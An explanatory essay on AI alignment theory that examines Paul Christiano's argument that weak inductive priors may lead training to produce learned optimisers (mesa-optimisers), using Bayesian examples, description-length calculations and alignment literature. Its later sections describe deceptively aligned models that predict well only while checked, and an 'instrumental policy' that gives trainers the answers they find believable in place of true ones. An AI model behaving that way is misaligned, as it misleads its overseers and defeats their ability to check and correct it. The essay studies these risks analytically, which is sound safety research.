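# Do weak priors push machine learning systems to learn their own optimisers?

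## What is a prior in machine learning, and what is a learned optimiser?

Machine learning produces computer programs by fitting them to examples. Examples alone never determine the result, because any finite set of them fits an enormous number of rules that differ on unseen cases. A learning system therefore needs a tendency to fit some rules before others. Statisticians call this tendency a prior, and machine learning researchers usually call it an inductive bias.

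In 2020 Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), argued that a system with a poor prior will tend to learn a better one, which may take the form of a reasoner with its own goal. His argument involves three claims: that training puts a better prior inside the model, that this learned prior works by search, and that the search serves a goal other than the one the developers trained for. The first can be true even if the other two are false. Distinguishing them requires terms from statistics and AI safety research.

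### Priors and log loss

In Bayesian statistics a prior is a set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to rival hypotheses before seeing any data. Bayes' rule turns them into new probabilities once some data D arrive:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

Here P(h) is the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and P(D | h) is the probability of the data D given h. Dividing by P(D) makes the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses add up to one.

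Take a coin that is either fair or has heads on both sides, and suppose it lands heads every time. Over five flips a fair coin does this with probability 1/32, a two-headed coin with certainty. An observer who began by giving the two-headed coin a 1 in 100 chance should now give it 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/32), or about 24%. Other starting points lead elsewhere:

| Prior probability of two heads | After 5 heads | After 10 heads | After 20 heads |
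|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 24% | 91% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 51% |

Each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, so halving the prior probability of that means the observer needs roughly one more flip to become equally confident. With enough flips all three observers agree, but an observer with a bad prior needs more of them.

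Log loss measures that penalty. The loss for a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2, two bits if it was 1/4, and zero if it was 1. The losses for a series of forecasts add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole series of outcomes. Over twenty heads in a row, the total loss is 1 bit for the observer who began at even odds, 6.6 bits for the one who began at 1 in 100, and 19 bits for the one who began at 1 in a million.

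The first stage of training a language model reduces this penalty, or loss, on a vast body of text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed the loss as a common measure for comparing different AI companies' models and released OpenAI's own figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used those figures to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

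### The prior of a neural network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training starts them at random values and changes them gradually, usually by gradient descent, in which a program repeatedly works out which small change to the parameters would lower the loss and makes that change. The network has a prior even though nobody writes down the prior probabilities. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured such a prior in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, defining the prior probability of a function as the chance that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes it before any training.

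In the experiment, a network had to label each string of seven zeros and ones with a zero or a one. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Random networks produced regular functions vastly more often than irregular ones, and the probability of a function fell by roughly half for each extra bit of complexity.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked among these at random did no better than chance on the rest. Ordinary networks did much better when the target function was simple. Drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution weakened the preference for simplicity and made results on simple targets markedly worse, even though the simplest functions still had about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This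 happened because the number of functions doubles with each bit of complexity, so complicated functions are numerous enough to outweigh a preference for simplicity that is only slightly too weak. On very complex targets, both kinds of network did badly.

In these experiments, gradient descent found functions of each complexity about as often as Bayes' rule predicted from the measured prior, so the architecture and initial parameters explained most of the outcome. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the training method adds its own biases, which they think probably matter more in large models such as GPT-4. A network's built-in prior is the joint effect of its architecture, initial parameters and training method.

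A preference of this kind rules nothing out. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls it a soft inductive bias, whereas a hard one removes options altogether, and illustrates the difference with curve fitting. Allowing only straight lines and parabolas stops a curve from fitting the noise in the data, but fails when the true curve is more complicated. A soft bias instead allows powers up to the fifteenth and penalises the higher ones more, which in Wilson's tests did as well as or better than the alternatives at every amount of data. A bad prior can also go unnoticed. Penalising every power equally looks neutral, but it makes the kind of curve that occurs in practice very improbable, and Wilson traces a well-known textbook conclusion (that curves of middling complexity are best) to this choice.

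### Weak priors, flat and otherwise

A prior is weak when it gives little probability to the data that actually occur, so the learner needs many examples and generalises poorly from few. The work of Mingard and colleagues suggests measuring how well a prior matches the data by adding up the prior probabilities of all the functions that agree with the training examples. This sum is the chance that a random, untrained network would get every example right. The larger it is, the lower the error that theory can guarantee on new inputs.

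A flat prior treats all possibilities alike, so whether a learner can learn from data with one depends on what counts as a possibility. Even odds between a fair coin and a two-headed coin are flat, and a learner that starts with them will almost always favour the right coin within five flips. A prior that is flat over all *sequences* of flips gives each sequence of n flips the probability 2⁻ⁿ, as a fair coin does, so after a thousand heads it still gives the next flip a one-half chance of being heads. A learner with this prior can't learn anything from data, including a better prior. The argument that weak priors lead systems to learn better ones therefore can't use "weak" to mean flat in this sense. It needs a prior with enough structure to learn from data, but the wrong kind of structure.

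Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that ordinary networks have a strong prior towards simple functions, and that this prior is wrong for some tasks. Much of it comes from the activation function, a small formula that every unit of the network applies to its input. The researchers used a second, outer training loop to redesign this formula for each task so that the network would generalise better. The redesign gained almost nothing for sorting images into classes, and one version closely resembled a formula already in wide use. The new formulas clearly helped when the network had to read the same images and output the class as a number on a scale, because they made functions with sharp jumps easier to learn. On 16 sets of tabular data, they also closed the gap by which plain networks usually trail decision trees, an older method that sorts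 cases by a series of yes-or-no questions.

A strong prior can do worse than a flat one. Suppose an observer believes a coin has tails on both sides and allows only a one in a million chance that it is fair. Twenty heads in a row would give this observer 40 bits of surprise, compared with 20 for the observer who treats all sequences as equally likely. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) uses a similar example of stubborn belief to make the general point that whether a bias helps or hurts depends on the truth about the data.

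### Description length and the universal prior

Description length is the number of bits it takes to specify a program or a model in a given language. A record of a million coin flips that all land heads has a short description, since a program of a few dozen characters can print it. A record of a million random fair flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general procedure can compute this length, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper bound, and Wilson bounds the complexity of trained networks this way.

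Now feed a computer random bits and run them as a program. The chance of hitting on a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ, so short programs come up far more often than long ones. The universal prior is, informally, the distribution of what such random programs print. In Ray Solomonoff's version from the 1960s, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) states it, the probability of a sequence x is

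$$S(x) = \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, q(x)$$

where q runs over every predictor that one can program in the chosen language, ℓ(q) is the length of its program in bits, and q(x) is the probability it gives to x. Because every computable predictor gets some weight, the mixture eventually predicts about as well as the best of them. Two drawbacks come with this generality. No computer can calculate the sum exactly, and a predictor that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The universal prior is also very far from flat: a predictor whose program is 20 bits longer starts with a millionth of the weight. That leaves it free to be badly matched to the actual world, and Christiano's argument starts from the suspicion that it is.

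Data compression connects log loss to description length. Given any predictor, arithmetic coding can store a text in at most 2 bits more than the predictor's total log loss on it, a bound that *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) builds on. Decompressing the text also requires the predictor, so a strict count includes the bits of the model's parameters, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out. A model that contains a better prior may therefore take more bits to describe and still give a smaller total, if it saves enough bits on the data.

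### Optimisers, bottle caps and learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of a learned optimiser. A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through parameters for those with a low loss, and so does a route planner that compares paths by their length.

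A bottle cap is not an optimiser. It reliably keeps water in the bottle, but nothing in the cap compares options. The optimiser is the person who designed it. Filan gives this example in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, crediting it to Abram Demski, and adds a harder one. Filan's liver keeps Filan's bank balance far higher than it would otherwise be, because Filan would die without it and stop earning money. A liver is too complex to dismiss as a simple rigid object, as one could with the cap, but it still seems wrong to describe it as optimising a bank balance.

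Training is a form of optimisation, so a trained network that searches is an optimiser produced by another optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the "base optimiser" and the learned optimiser a "mesa-optimiser", from a Greek word for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta". The learned optimiser is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, and the definition does not require a smaller agent inside it. Teney and colleagues used *meta*-optimisation when they redesigned activation functions with an outer loop, which they deliberately placed one level above ordinary training.

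A network can learn a prior without learning to search. Suppose a network has trained on flips from thousands of coins. It now starts each new sequence with the right odds that the coin is two-headed, and updates those odds by a fixed formula. Its prior is better than it was before training, but the network doesn't compare options or have an objective.

### Two objectives

The training objective, or base objective, is the score the training process uses to select parameters. For a language model, this is initially log loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage, in which reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant, and the score is a reward. The internal objective, or mesa-objective, is the criterion a learned optimiser uses to score its own options. Programmers specify the training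 objective but not the internal one, which is whatever criterion training happened to find that led to good performance on the training examples.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward, so nobody can tell from the training score which objective the agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, travel just as skilfully to a red object, or get lost. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent that goes to the red object pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not beyond it.

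Outer alignment is the problem of making the training objective match what the programmers want. Inner alignment is the separate problem of making the internal objective match the training objective. Rewarding the agent for reaching doors when the programmers wanted it to leave the building would be an outer failure. Chasing red things is an inner failure only if the agent searches using an internal objective, because a reflex that steers towards red would produce the same path through the maze without one.

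### A definition without a test

The 2019 definition concerns what happens inside a system. One can always infer some objective from behaviour, and in the paper's terms even a brick has a "behavioural objective". Hubinger defended this focus on internals in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. A model that searches and a model made of many separate rules of thumb can act identically throughout training and then behave differently in a new situation. Which one training is more likely to produce depends on which internal structure is simpler or easier for gradient descent to reach.

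One reader of Filan's post preferred a behavioural criterion, that a true optimiser achieves its goal in a much wider range of circumstances than a bottle cap does, including hostile ones. This criterion is testable, but a system with enough rules of thumb would also meet it. Meeting it therefore doesn't show that the learned prior works by search, which is the second of the three claims.

The structural definition, by contrast, is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimiser and that, with limited tools for inspecting networks, it would be hard to judge whether a given model was one. Filan, who had asked for a definition that could be checked against a system's code without running it, wrote in a later review of the post that, to Filan's knowledge, nobody had developed one. Even readable code can be misleading, as Filan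 illustrated in the AXRP interview with a badly written program for finding the shortest route, in which a variable called "utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "maximizer" actually minimises. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the reverse of what the labels suggest, so anyone inspecting a model has to understand what its parts do as well as find them.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. Finding search inside a network would therefore not show that the network pursues a stable goal.

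## What is the argument, step by step?

Christiano's 2020 essay *Better priors as a safety problem* starts from the claim that neural networks have the wrong built-in prior, so they need a great deal of data and generalise in ways that people would not endorse. Christiano thinks this is a safety problem as well as a performance problem, for two reasons. First, although the bad prior slows down both developers whose systems do what people want and developers whose systems don't, it may handicap some goals more than others. Second, a model that overcomes the handicap by acquiring a better prior may be an agent with purposes of its own.

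### Direct and indirect beliefs

Most of the reasoning concerns universal priors, although Christiano expects it to apply equally well to neural networks, which can also represent a very broad range of functions. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is some constant c greater than zero such that

$$P(x) > c\,Q(x)$$

for every possible sequence of data x. In terms of log loss, P's total on any data exceeds Q's by less than log₂(1/c) bits. That penalty stays fixed as the data grow, so with enough data any two universal priors reach the same conclusions. With limited data the penalty can be a large part of the total, and it then matters a lot which universal prior the learner started from.

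A universal prior can contain a belief about the world directly or indirectly. In the coin example, a direct program describes a particular coin, such as one with heads on both sides, and predicts the flips accordingly. An indirect program describes a way of learning about coins. It starts with odds on each kind of coin and updates them as the flips come in, so it is itself a prior inside the larger one. If the programming language makes every program needlessly long, the best explanation of some data may even begin by defining a better language. Christiano sees no sharp line between direct and indirect programs but finds the distinction useful for intuition.

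People's own beliefs are mostly direct. They think the universe is lawful and fairly simple, not that it is a hypothesis in the mind of an agent trying to predict something. Christiano nevertheless expects indirect programs to dominate a universal prior on realistic data, because drawing a program at random is a poor way to guess what the world is like, even in a sensible language. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its particular world could guess better just by thinking.

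Christiano's simplest example of such thinking is "I think, therefore I am". An agent can set aside every program under which it would not exist or nothing it does would matter. These are the overwhelming majority of programs, and their weight passes to those that remain, including the one that describes the real world. If the remaining programs held a thousandth of the original weight, each would become a thousand times more probable, which saves about 10 bits. The agent can also ask what kinds of description make sense, instead of accepting the programming language it was given, though Christiano calls gains like this "slippery" to talk about.

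The example excludes two kinds of worlds, for different reasons. Excluding worlds without the agent is ordinary inference from a fact the agent knows. Excluding worlds in which its actions make no difference is closer to a betting strategy, since the agent loses nothing by being wrong about them. This second step improves predictions only if the data come from a world where actions matter. It is also unclear how much either step would help a network that sorts photographs. Rohin Shah, who ran the weekly *Alignment Newsletter*, gave a more everyday reason for thinking that better priors exist: human priors include causal reasoning and logic, which the priors of neural networks lack.

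### Seven premises

Christiano wrote the argument as continuous prose. Numbered, it comes to this:

1. The learning system's built-in prior is poor. It gives a low probability to the data that actually occur.
2. A reasoner with enough time to think could find a better prior.
3. Such a reasoner is cheap to specify, compared with the bits that its better prior saves on the data.
4. The training process therefore selects a model that predicts by way of such a reasoner.
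5. The simplest good priors are goal-directed, meaning that they are programs trying to predict well.
6. Many different goals would lead a reasoner to predict well as a means to something else.
7. The goal of the selected reasoner therefore need not be the one its developers wanted.

Premises 4 and 7 are conclusions from what comes before them, and the other five need support of their own.

The argument depends heavily on premise 3. Christiano's condition is that specifying the agent should take little complexity relative to the prior improbability of the data. This is too loose, because the reasoner must take fewer bits to describe than it saves. Suppose the best direct program has a total of 1,000 bits, counting its length and its log loss. Adding a reasoner that takes 300 bits to describe and saves 200 brings the total to 1,100, so the prior still favours the direct program, even though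 the reasoner is small relative to the improbability of the data.

Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) goes through the arguments about whether a learned optimiser takes more bits to describe than a plain predictor. It seems to take more, because it needs a goal and a way of planning as well as the model of the world that a plain predictor needs, and one that deceives its developers also has to understand its own training. The difference is smaller if the data record the behaviour of people who want things and make plans, as written text does. Any good predictor then has to describe wanting and planning, and a learned optimiser can reuse that description. A short piece of inserted code might also turn any harmless predictor into one that predicts well now and misbehaves later, in which case the harmless and misbehaving versions would never differ much in length.

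Demski concludes that nobody knows how to prove that learned optimisers take more bits to describe than harmless predictors. With such a proof, developers could pick the simplest model that fits the data. The lack of a proof is a serious gap in the case for safety, but it doesn't establish premise 3. Reusing a description brings the learned optimiser's length close to the plain predictor's, but premise 3 requires the optimiser's total length to be shorter once the savings on the data are counted.

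Premise 4 assumes that training chooses among models roughly as a universal prior does, by weighing their length against their fit. Christiano's essay doesn't derive this for gradient descent. Lukas Finnveden's *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* makes the parallel explicit. In both settings, the worry is that the learner's inductive biases favour power-seeking reasoners, which predict the training data correctly in order to survive selection and then change their behaviour when deployment brings new inputs. This parallel doesn't establish that the same mechanism operates in both settings, or how closely real training resembles the ideal case.

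In premise 5, a prior becomes a goal-directed agent, though at this stage its only goal is to make good predictions. Christiano treats the premise as already argued elsewhere, for an ideal learner that uses Solomonoff's prior and for models that answer questions in ordinary language. One argument for the premise is that a reasoner that values some results more than others can decide what is worth thinking about, so a limit on computing time might favour such a reasoner over a program that works through the physics. Demski reports this argument and thinks too little is known to judge it.

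Premise 6 requires considerably more. A reasoner that predicts well as a means to something else must care about what happens after the current prediction and understand that bad predictions would get it altered or replaced. If it does both, its training score is the same whether it wants accuracy for its own sake or for some further purpose. The built-in prior then determines which goal is learned. It favours whichever is easiest to specify, and there is no particular reason why this should be the one the developers intended. Demski similarly points out that, for learned optimisers in general, no formal result connects the internal objective to the training objective.

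### The phrase "incentive to learn a mesa optimizer"

The best-known version of the argument is in Shah's 2020 summary for the newsletter. Shah wrote that because the prior of neural networks is so weak, there is an incentive to learn a better prior and let it perform the task, and that this is "effectively an incentive for the neural net to learn a mesa optimizer". Christiano's essay refers to agents and consequentialists (reasoners that choose actions for their results) instead of mesa optimizers, and it calls the built-in prior "wrong" rather than weak. Shah uses the word "effectively" in place of the steps from a better prior to a system that searches, which are premises 2 to 5 in the numbered version.

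Shah posted the summary as a comment under the essay about nine days before the newsletter was due, explaining that this was partly because of doubts about whether it was correct and to give people time to point out flaws. The sentence about mesa-optimisers then appeared in the newsletter unchanged. Christiano's replies under the essay are about a different remark, on why it seems absurd to infer that the world is a rational agent's dream. They neither correct nor endorse the sentence about mesa-optimisers, so it is safest to treat it as Shah's reading.

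### Questions nobody can check

The first harm Christiano names is bad generalisation to questions whose answers people cannot verify. An earlier essay, *Inaccessible information* (2020), explains how this would happen.

Suppose a model has learned to predict what Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare each prediction with what Alice does say. To predict well, the model has probably learned something about what Alice is thinking, but nobody can directly train it to report her thoughts because nobody can check whether the reports are true. Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also provide it without further help. He calls all other information inaccessible. As an example of the second kind of accessible information, a model that forecasts the next day by accurate physical simulation might forecast the next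 month equally well, though Christiano is unsure how often this kind of transfer happens. How much money someone really has may be inaccessible, even though the figure on their bank statement is accessible.

The argument involves three models. M answers only accessible questions. M* is the model people want, which uses M's knowledge to answer the other questions truthfully. The third follows what Christiano calls the *instrumental policy*, giving whatever answer will get the best score.

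| Model | "What will Alice say next?" | "Is Alice actually happy?" | What a description of it must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | Its best prediction | Nothing coherent | Knowledge of the world, Alice included |
| M* | Its best prediction | What its picture of Alice's mind implies | M, plus machinery for putting that picture into words |
| Instrumental policy | Its best prediction | Whatever the trainers will find most believable | M, plus a rule that swaps one question for another |

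The trainers might use a loss that rewards correct answers where they can check them and consistent, plausible answers where they can't. This rules out M, which doesn't make up credible stories about Alice's feelings, but it doesn't rule out the instrumental policy, which answers every question with whatever it predicts would make the trainer happiest. The trainers' reactions are accessible, so M already has what it needs to predict them, and turning it into the instrumental policy may take very few extra bits. M*, by contrast, needs a whole mechanism to translate its internal picture into language. A built-in prior that favours short descriptions would then favour the instrumental policy.

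The scores may not help either. While M models people poorly, the instrumental policy scores badly because it misjudges what the trainers will believe. Once M models the world and its own training about as well as a person would, Christiano expects the instrumental policy to score at least as well as M*. It can even score better, because the truth sometimes looks wrong to the trainers. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model predicting that Bob will refuse ice cream. The true reason is that he refuses it every third day, but the trainers may find it more convincing to hear that he refuses it on cold days and that today is cold.

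*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) gives an astronomy example of the problem. People who have never heard of Newton's laws train a network to predict where the planets will appear, then want it to explain in plain language why the planets move as they do. They can reward accurate predictions and short, plausible explanations, but they can't reward true explanations because they don't know the laws. One reader objected that the network may not have found Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without them. The objection also applies to the Alice example, which assumes that M contains the fact people want in a form that some translation could extract.

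Christiano acknowledged that honest answers would take slightly less computation, because the instrumental policy works out what is true and then also has to decide what to say. A training method that penalised computing time might therefore favour M*. Christiano doubted that this would be enough by itself, because the preference for simple models helps learning and developers can't discard it without losing performance.

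*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021) reports that many of the machine learning researchers Christiano had talked to over seven years were optimistic, and that a large fraction of the optimists expected the opposite, that sufficiently capable models would report their beliefs honestly instead of gaming the loss. The disagreement is about description length. The optimists are right if honest reporting is a simple addition to a model that already represents the answer. Christiano's case depends on there being no short description of how to translate the model's beliefs into honest answers, and it doesn't estimate the description length of either honest reporting or gaming the loss.

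Christiano argues that the bad prior matters, even though all developers share it, because it handicaps some of them more than others. An agent that serves people has to know how things are really going for them, which is often inaccessible. Christiano compares people who rely only on what they can check to a company that tests every decision against easily measured quantities. Its code would become unmaintainable and it would lose its customers' goodwill, because the measurements capture neither maintainability nor goodwill. An agent with a simpler goal may never face this problem. If it aims at total reward over the next fifty years, for instance, it may only have to extend a quantity that its training already measured over fifty minutes. An agent needs one particular quantity to be accessible to promote human flourishing, but the accessibility of *any* long-term goal is enough to make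 an agent dangerous.

### Good predictions for other reasons

Christiano calls the second harm treacherous behaviour. A model with an unrelated goal predicts well while people check its predictions, because the training process would change it if it predicted poorly. Once the checks stop, it no longer has that reason to predict well and may do something catastrophic. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of learned optimiser deceptively aligned.

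Finnveden adds that a model with the lowest possible loss on every input it ever met could not behave this way. If it answers every scientific question correctly, it can't pursue anything else, because changing an answer would make it wrong. A model can pursue something else only because people test it on a finite set of questions, so they can't distinguish a model that is always right from one that is right just on the questions they test. Finnveden admits a complication, which is that a prediction can influence the event it predicts. Several different answers may then all come true, and the model could choose among them without increasing its loss.

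*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) classifies the first of Christiano's two harms as mostly a failure of outer alignment, because the training objective can only reward answers that look right to the trainers. It classifies the second as a failure of inner alignment. Christiano blames both on the built-in prior. In each case, several models fit the training data equally well, and the prior selects one that people would not have chosen.

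Christiano thought it unclear how serious the two problems are in practice. He saw a "reasonable chance" that they would cause trouble in actual systems, and considered them huge obstructions from a theoretical perspective. He wanted a solution that works in the worst case, even if that case never arrives, partly because it would avoid betting on unknown facts about future AI. He favoured giving the system the right prior from the start, so that no model inside it could gain by bringing a better one.

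### Which steps stand alone

Someone can accept premises 1 and 2 and reject the later ones. The first two show that a better prior exists and that a reasoner could find it, but a model could contain the reasoner's conclusions without containing the reasoner. For example, a statistician who has thought hard about coins can write the best starting odds and the updating formula on a card, and anyone can use the card without repeating the thought. There is reason to expect training to favour the statistician over the card only if the statistician has the shorter description. That is more plausible when there are too many conclusions to fit on a card, so premise 3 depends on how varied the data are as well as on how bad the built-in prior is.

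Hubinger and colleagues offer an analogy from biology, which they present only as evocative. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes. A plant follows rules that natural selection has tuned to its surroundings, without planning, much like a model with a good learned prior and no search. People make plans, and their goals often differ from what evolution selected for, for instance when they decide not to have children. They resemble the learned optimiser in premise 7.

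An intermediate case is a system that searches and has the right goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimiser robustly aligned if its internal objective agrees with the training objective on both past data and new kinds of input. Premises 1 to 5 don't rule this out. The instrumental policy is a related case. If it works by comparing possible answers and choosing the one with the lowest predicted loss, it is a learned optimiser by the 2019 definition, and its objective is the one the developers trained it on. It is still harmful, because that objective rewards believable answers. The first harm therefore doesn't depend on premises 6 and 7, and it would remain even if learned optimisers were proved never to acquire goals of their own.

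If premise 3 or premise 5 is false, developers lose one reason to expect a misaligned learned optimiser, but they still have no reason to rule one out. Demski complains that researchers often attack the stories about how such an optimiser might arise, as though refuting a story would remove the danger. One person Demski spoke to thought the problem affects systems trained to pursue rewards but not those trained only to predict, because the analogy with evolution seemed to fit only the former. For Demski, the core problem is that a broad class of models contains some misaligned optimisers that score very well, and nobody has an argument that training will avoid them.

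## How much does a learner gain from a better learned prior?

The number of bits a learned prior can save depends on how bad the built-in prior is. There is a limit to how bad a universal prior can be, and the proof of that limit also shows how many bits it takes to learn a better prior.

### The most a universal prior can lose

No term in Solomonoff's sum over predictors is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any one term. If a predictor Q has a program of ℓ bits, then for any data x

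$$P(x) \ge c\,Q(x), \qquad c = 2^{-\ell}$$

This is the inequality that defines a universal prior in Christiano's essay, now with a value for the constant c. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses it:

$$-\log_2 P(x) \le -\log_2 Q(x) + \log_2 \frac{1}{c} = -\log_2 Q(x) + \ell$$

The left side is P's total log loss on the data, and the first term on the right is Q's. A learner that starts from P therefore loses at most ℓ bits more than Q, no matter how much data there is. Q can be an indirect program, so the bound also covers learned priors.

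Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, reaches the same bound by feeding random bits to a universal machine. If the code for Q is l bits long, a fraction 2⁻ˡ of all random inputs begin with that code, and on those inputs the machine behaves exactly as Q would. The shortest code gives the best constant, and *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states the theorem using the shortest code, up to a fixed factor.

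One of the coin observers gave a two-headed coin a one in a million chance. This is c, so by the bound this observer can never fall more than 19.9 bits behind someone who was certain from the start that the coin had two heads. The gap is already 19 bits after twenty heads, and another million heads would add less than one bit. The average excess loss per flip would therefore fall from almost one bit to about 0.00002 bits.

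The guarantee can be useless when there is little data. Suppose the right predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe and the data are 1,000 coin flips. The bound allows an excess loss of 10,000 bits, but a forecaster who learns nothing and always gives even odds loses only 1,000. Lang proves a related result in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*: if a computable random process generates the data, the expected prediction errors add up to a finite total, even over an endless future. But that whole total can fall within the data a learner actually sees. Lang guesses that on short histories people should trust their evolved priors over Solomonoff's, because those may suit the actual universe better.

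The size of the constant depends on the programming language. According to *LT^2C^2* (2013), this dependence is negligible for very long sequences but "a fundamental problem" for short ones, since for any sequence, some language makes it as simple as possible. Young notes that a poor enough choice of language can make the error bound arbitrarily large. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that requiring a language that a short program can translate into some reference language only moves the choice to the reference language.

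No prior can do well on everything. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* uses a counting argument to show that, for most processes, a number of errors roughly proportional to the length of the process's description is unavoidable. A new prior can therefore improve on an old one only for particular kinds of data, unless some of the old prior's weight was wasted.

### A language with every character repeated

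Christiano's example of an indirect belief involves this kind of waste. It uses a programming language in which a program does nothing interesting unless each of its characters appears ten times in a row. A program that takes n bits in a sensible language takes 10n bits in this one. A prior built on this language is still universal, but nearly all its weight goes to programs that do nothing interesting.

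A program in the wasteful language can get around this by being an interpreter, which reads and runs code written in the sensible language. Suppose the interpreter takes 500 bits in the sensible language, and so 5,000 in the wasteful one, and that a running program can read the rest of its input unchanged, so code placed after the interpreter needs no repetition. A target program that takes 2,000 bits in the sensible language then takes 20,000 bits when written directly in the wasteful language, but only 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 bits through the interpreter.

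| Target program, in the sensible language | Direct route | Through the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 1,000 | 5,100 |
| 500 bits | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| 556 bits | 5,560 | 5,556 |
| 2,000 bits | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| 10,000 bits | 100,000 | 15,000 |

The two routes take the same number of bits when 10n = 5,000 + n, which gives n ≈ 556. Below that length, the interpreter takes more bits than it saves, even though the built-in language is very inefficient. Above it, the indirect route's advantage grows quickly, because each bit saved doubles a program's weight. At 2,000 bits, the indirect program starts with 2¹³⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the direct one.

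An interpreter can still be worth learning when each piece of data is simple, if there are enough pieces. If a collection contains unrelated documents that each need their own 200-bit program, one document takes 2,000 bits by the direct route and 5,200 by the interpreter route, because the interpreter itself takes 5,000. The learner encodes the interpreter only once, however many documents there are. Three documents therefore take 5,600 bits with the interpreter, compared with 6,000 directly, and a thousand take 205,000, compared with 2,000,000.

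Young's paper describes an ideal learner that does this for all languages at once. It starts with a weight on every universal machine, in effect a prior over priors, and multiplies each weight by the probability that the machine assigned to each sequence in the training set. Young shows that this is equivalent to a Solomonoff learner switching to a machine that predicts the training set better. The learner's total loss exceeds that of the true source of the data by less than minus the logarithm of the source's initial weight, so the average excess per sequence shrinks towards zero as sequences accumulate. Young also proves that these mixtures are exactly the Solomonoff priors. In the ideal case, learning a better prior therefore requires only ordinary Bayesian updating.

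By these figures, a learner would gain little from having the right prior built in from the start. On the thousand documents, a learner that began with the sensible language would need 200,000 bits, only 5,000 fewer than the learner that had to acquire the interpreter. When data are plentiful, the improvement in score is therefore small, and the case for Christiano's preferred remedy has to rest mainly on safety.

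### What a reasoner would have to beat

The interpreter is a better prior than the one the learner started with, but it does not search or have a goal. It translates each instruction by a fixed rule, without comparing or scoring options. The 13,000 bits it saves on the 2,000-bit program therefore give the learner a strong incentive to learn a better prior, but none to learn an optimiser.

A goal-directed reasoner must therefore beat the best learned prior of this plainer kind, as well as the direct route. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reasoner takes 6,000 bits to describe in the wasteful language and can shorten any target program by a quarter. On the 2,000-bit target its total is 6,000 + 1,500 = 7,500 bits, which is far less than the direct route's 20,000 but more than the interpreter's 7,000. The reasoner and the interpreter tie at a target of 4,000 bits, and for longer targets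 the reasoner needs fewer bits. The universality inequality does not determine which case is realistic.

How much the reasoner gains depends on whether its savings grow with the data. "I think, therefore I am" saves a fixed number of bits, because an agent can exclude the worlds that don't contain it only once. To offset 6,000 bits by itself, this step would have to exclude all but 2⁻⁶⁰⁰⁰ of the prior's weight. Christiano doesn't estimate the fraction. Finding better descriptions for one new problem after another could save bits without limit, so it is a more promising source of pressure towards a reasoner.

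### The maze, and search as compression

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues) gives a reason to think that the shortest learned procedure will sometimes be a search. A program that spells out a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) may be very long. A much shorter program can produce the same behaviour by searching for good actions, so a training process biased towards short programs would favour it.

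In their example, a model receives a single maze as input and has to output a path from start to finish. If the path passes 10,000 forks, each with two branches, a list of the correct turns takes 10,000 bits. A general routine for finding paths might take only 2,000 bits. A strong preference for short programs would then select the routine, which can also solve other mazes. Training on one problem is enough for this if the problem is complicated enough and the preference for brevity is strong enough.

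The comparison leaves out programs that are neither lists of answers nor searches. In a maze whose walls all connect to its outer boundary, a walker can get from entrance to exit by keeping one hand on the wall. A program can follow this rule on the map and then delete the detours into dead ends, without scoring one path against another. If the task requires the shortest path through a maze with loops, this method fails and search becomes more attractive. The maze example shows only that a search can be shorter than a list of answers, not that it is the shortest program available.

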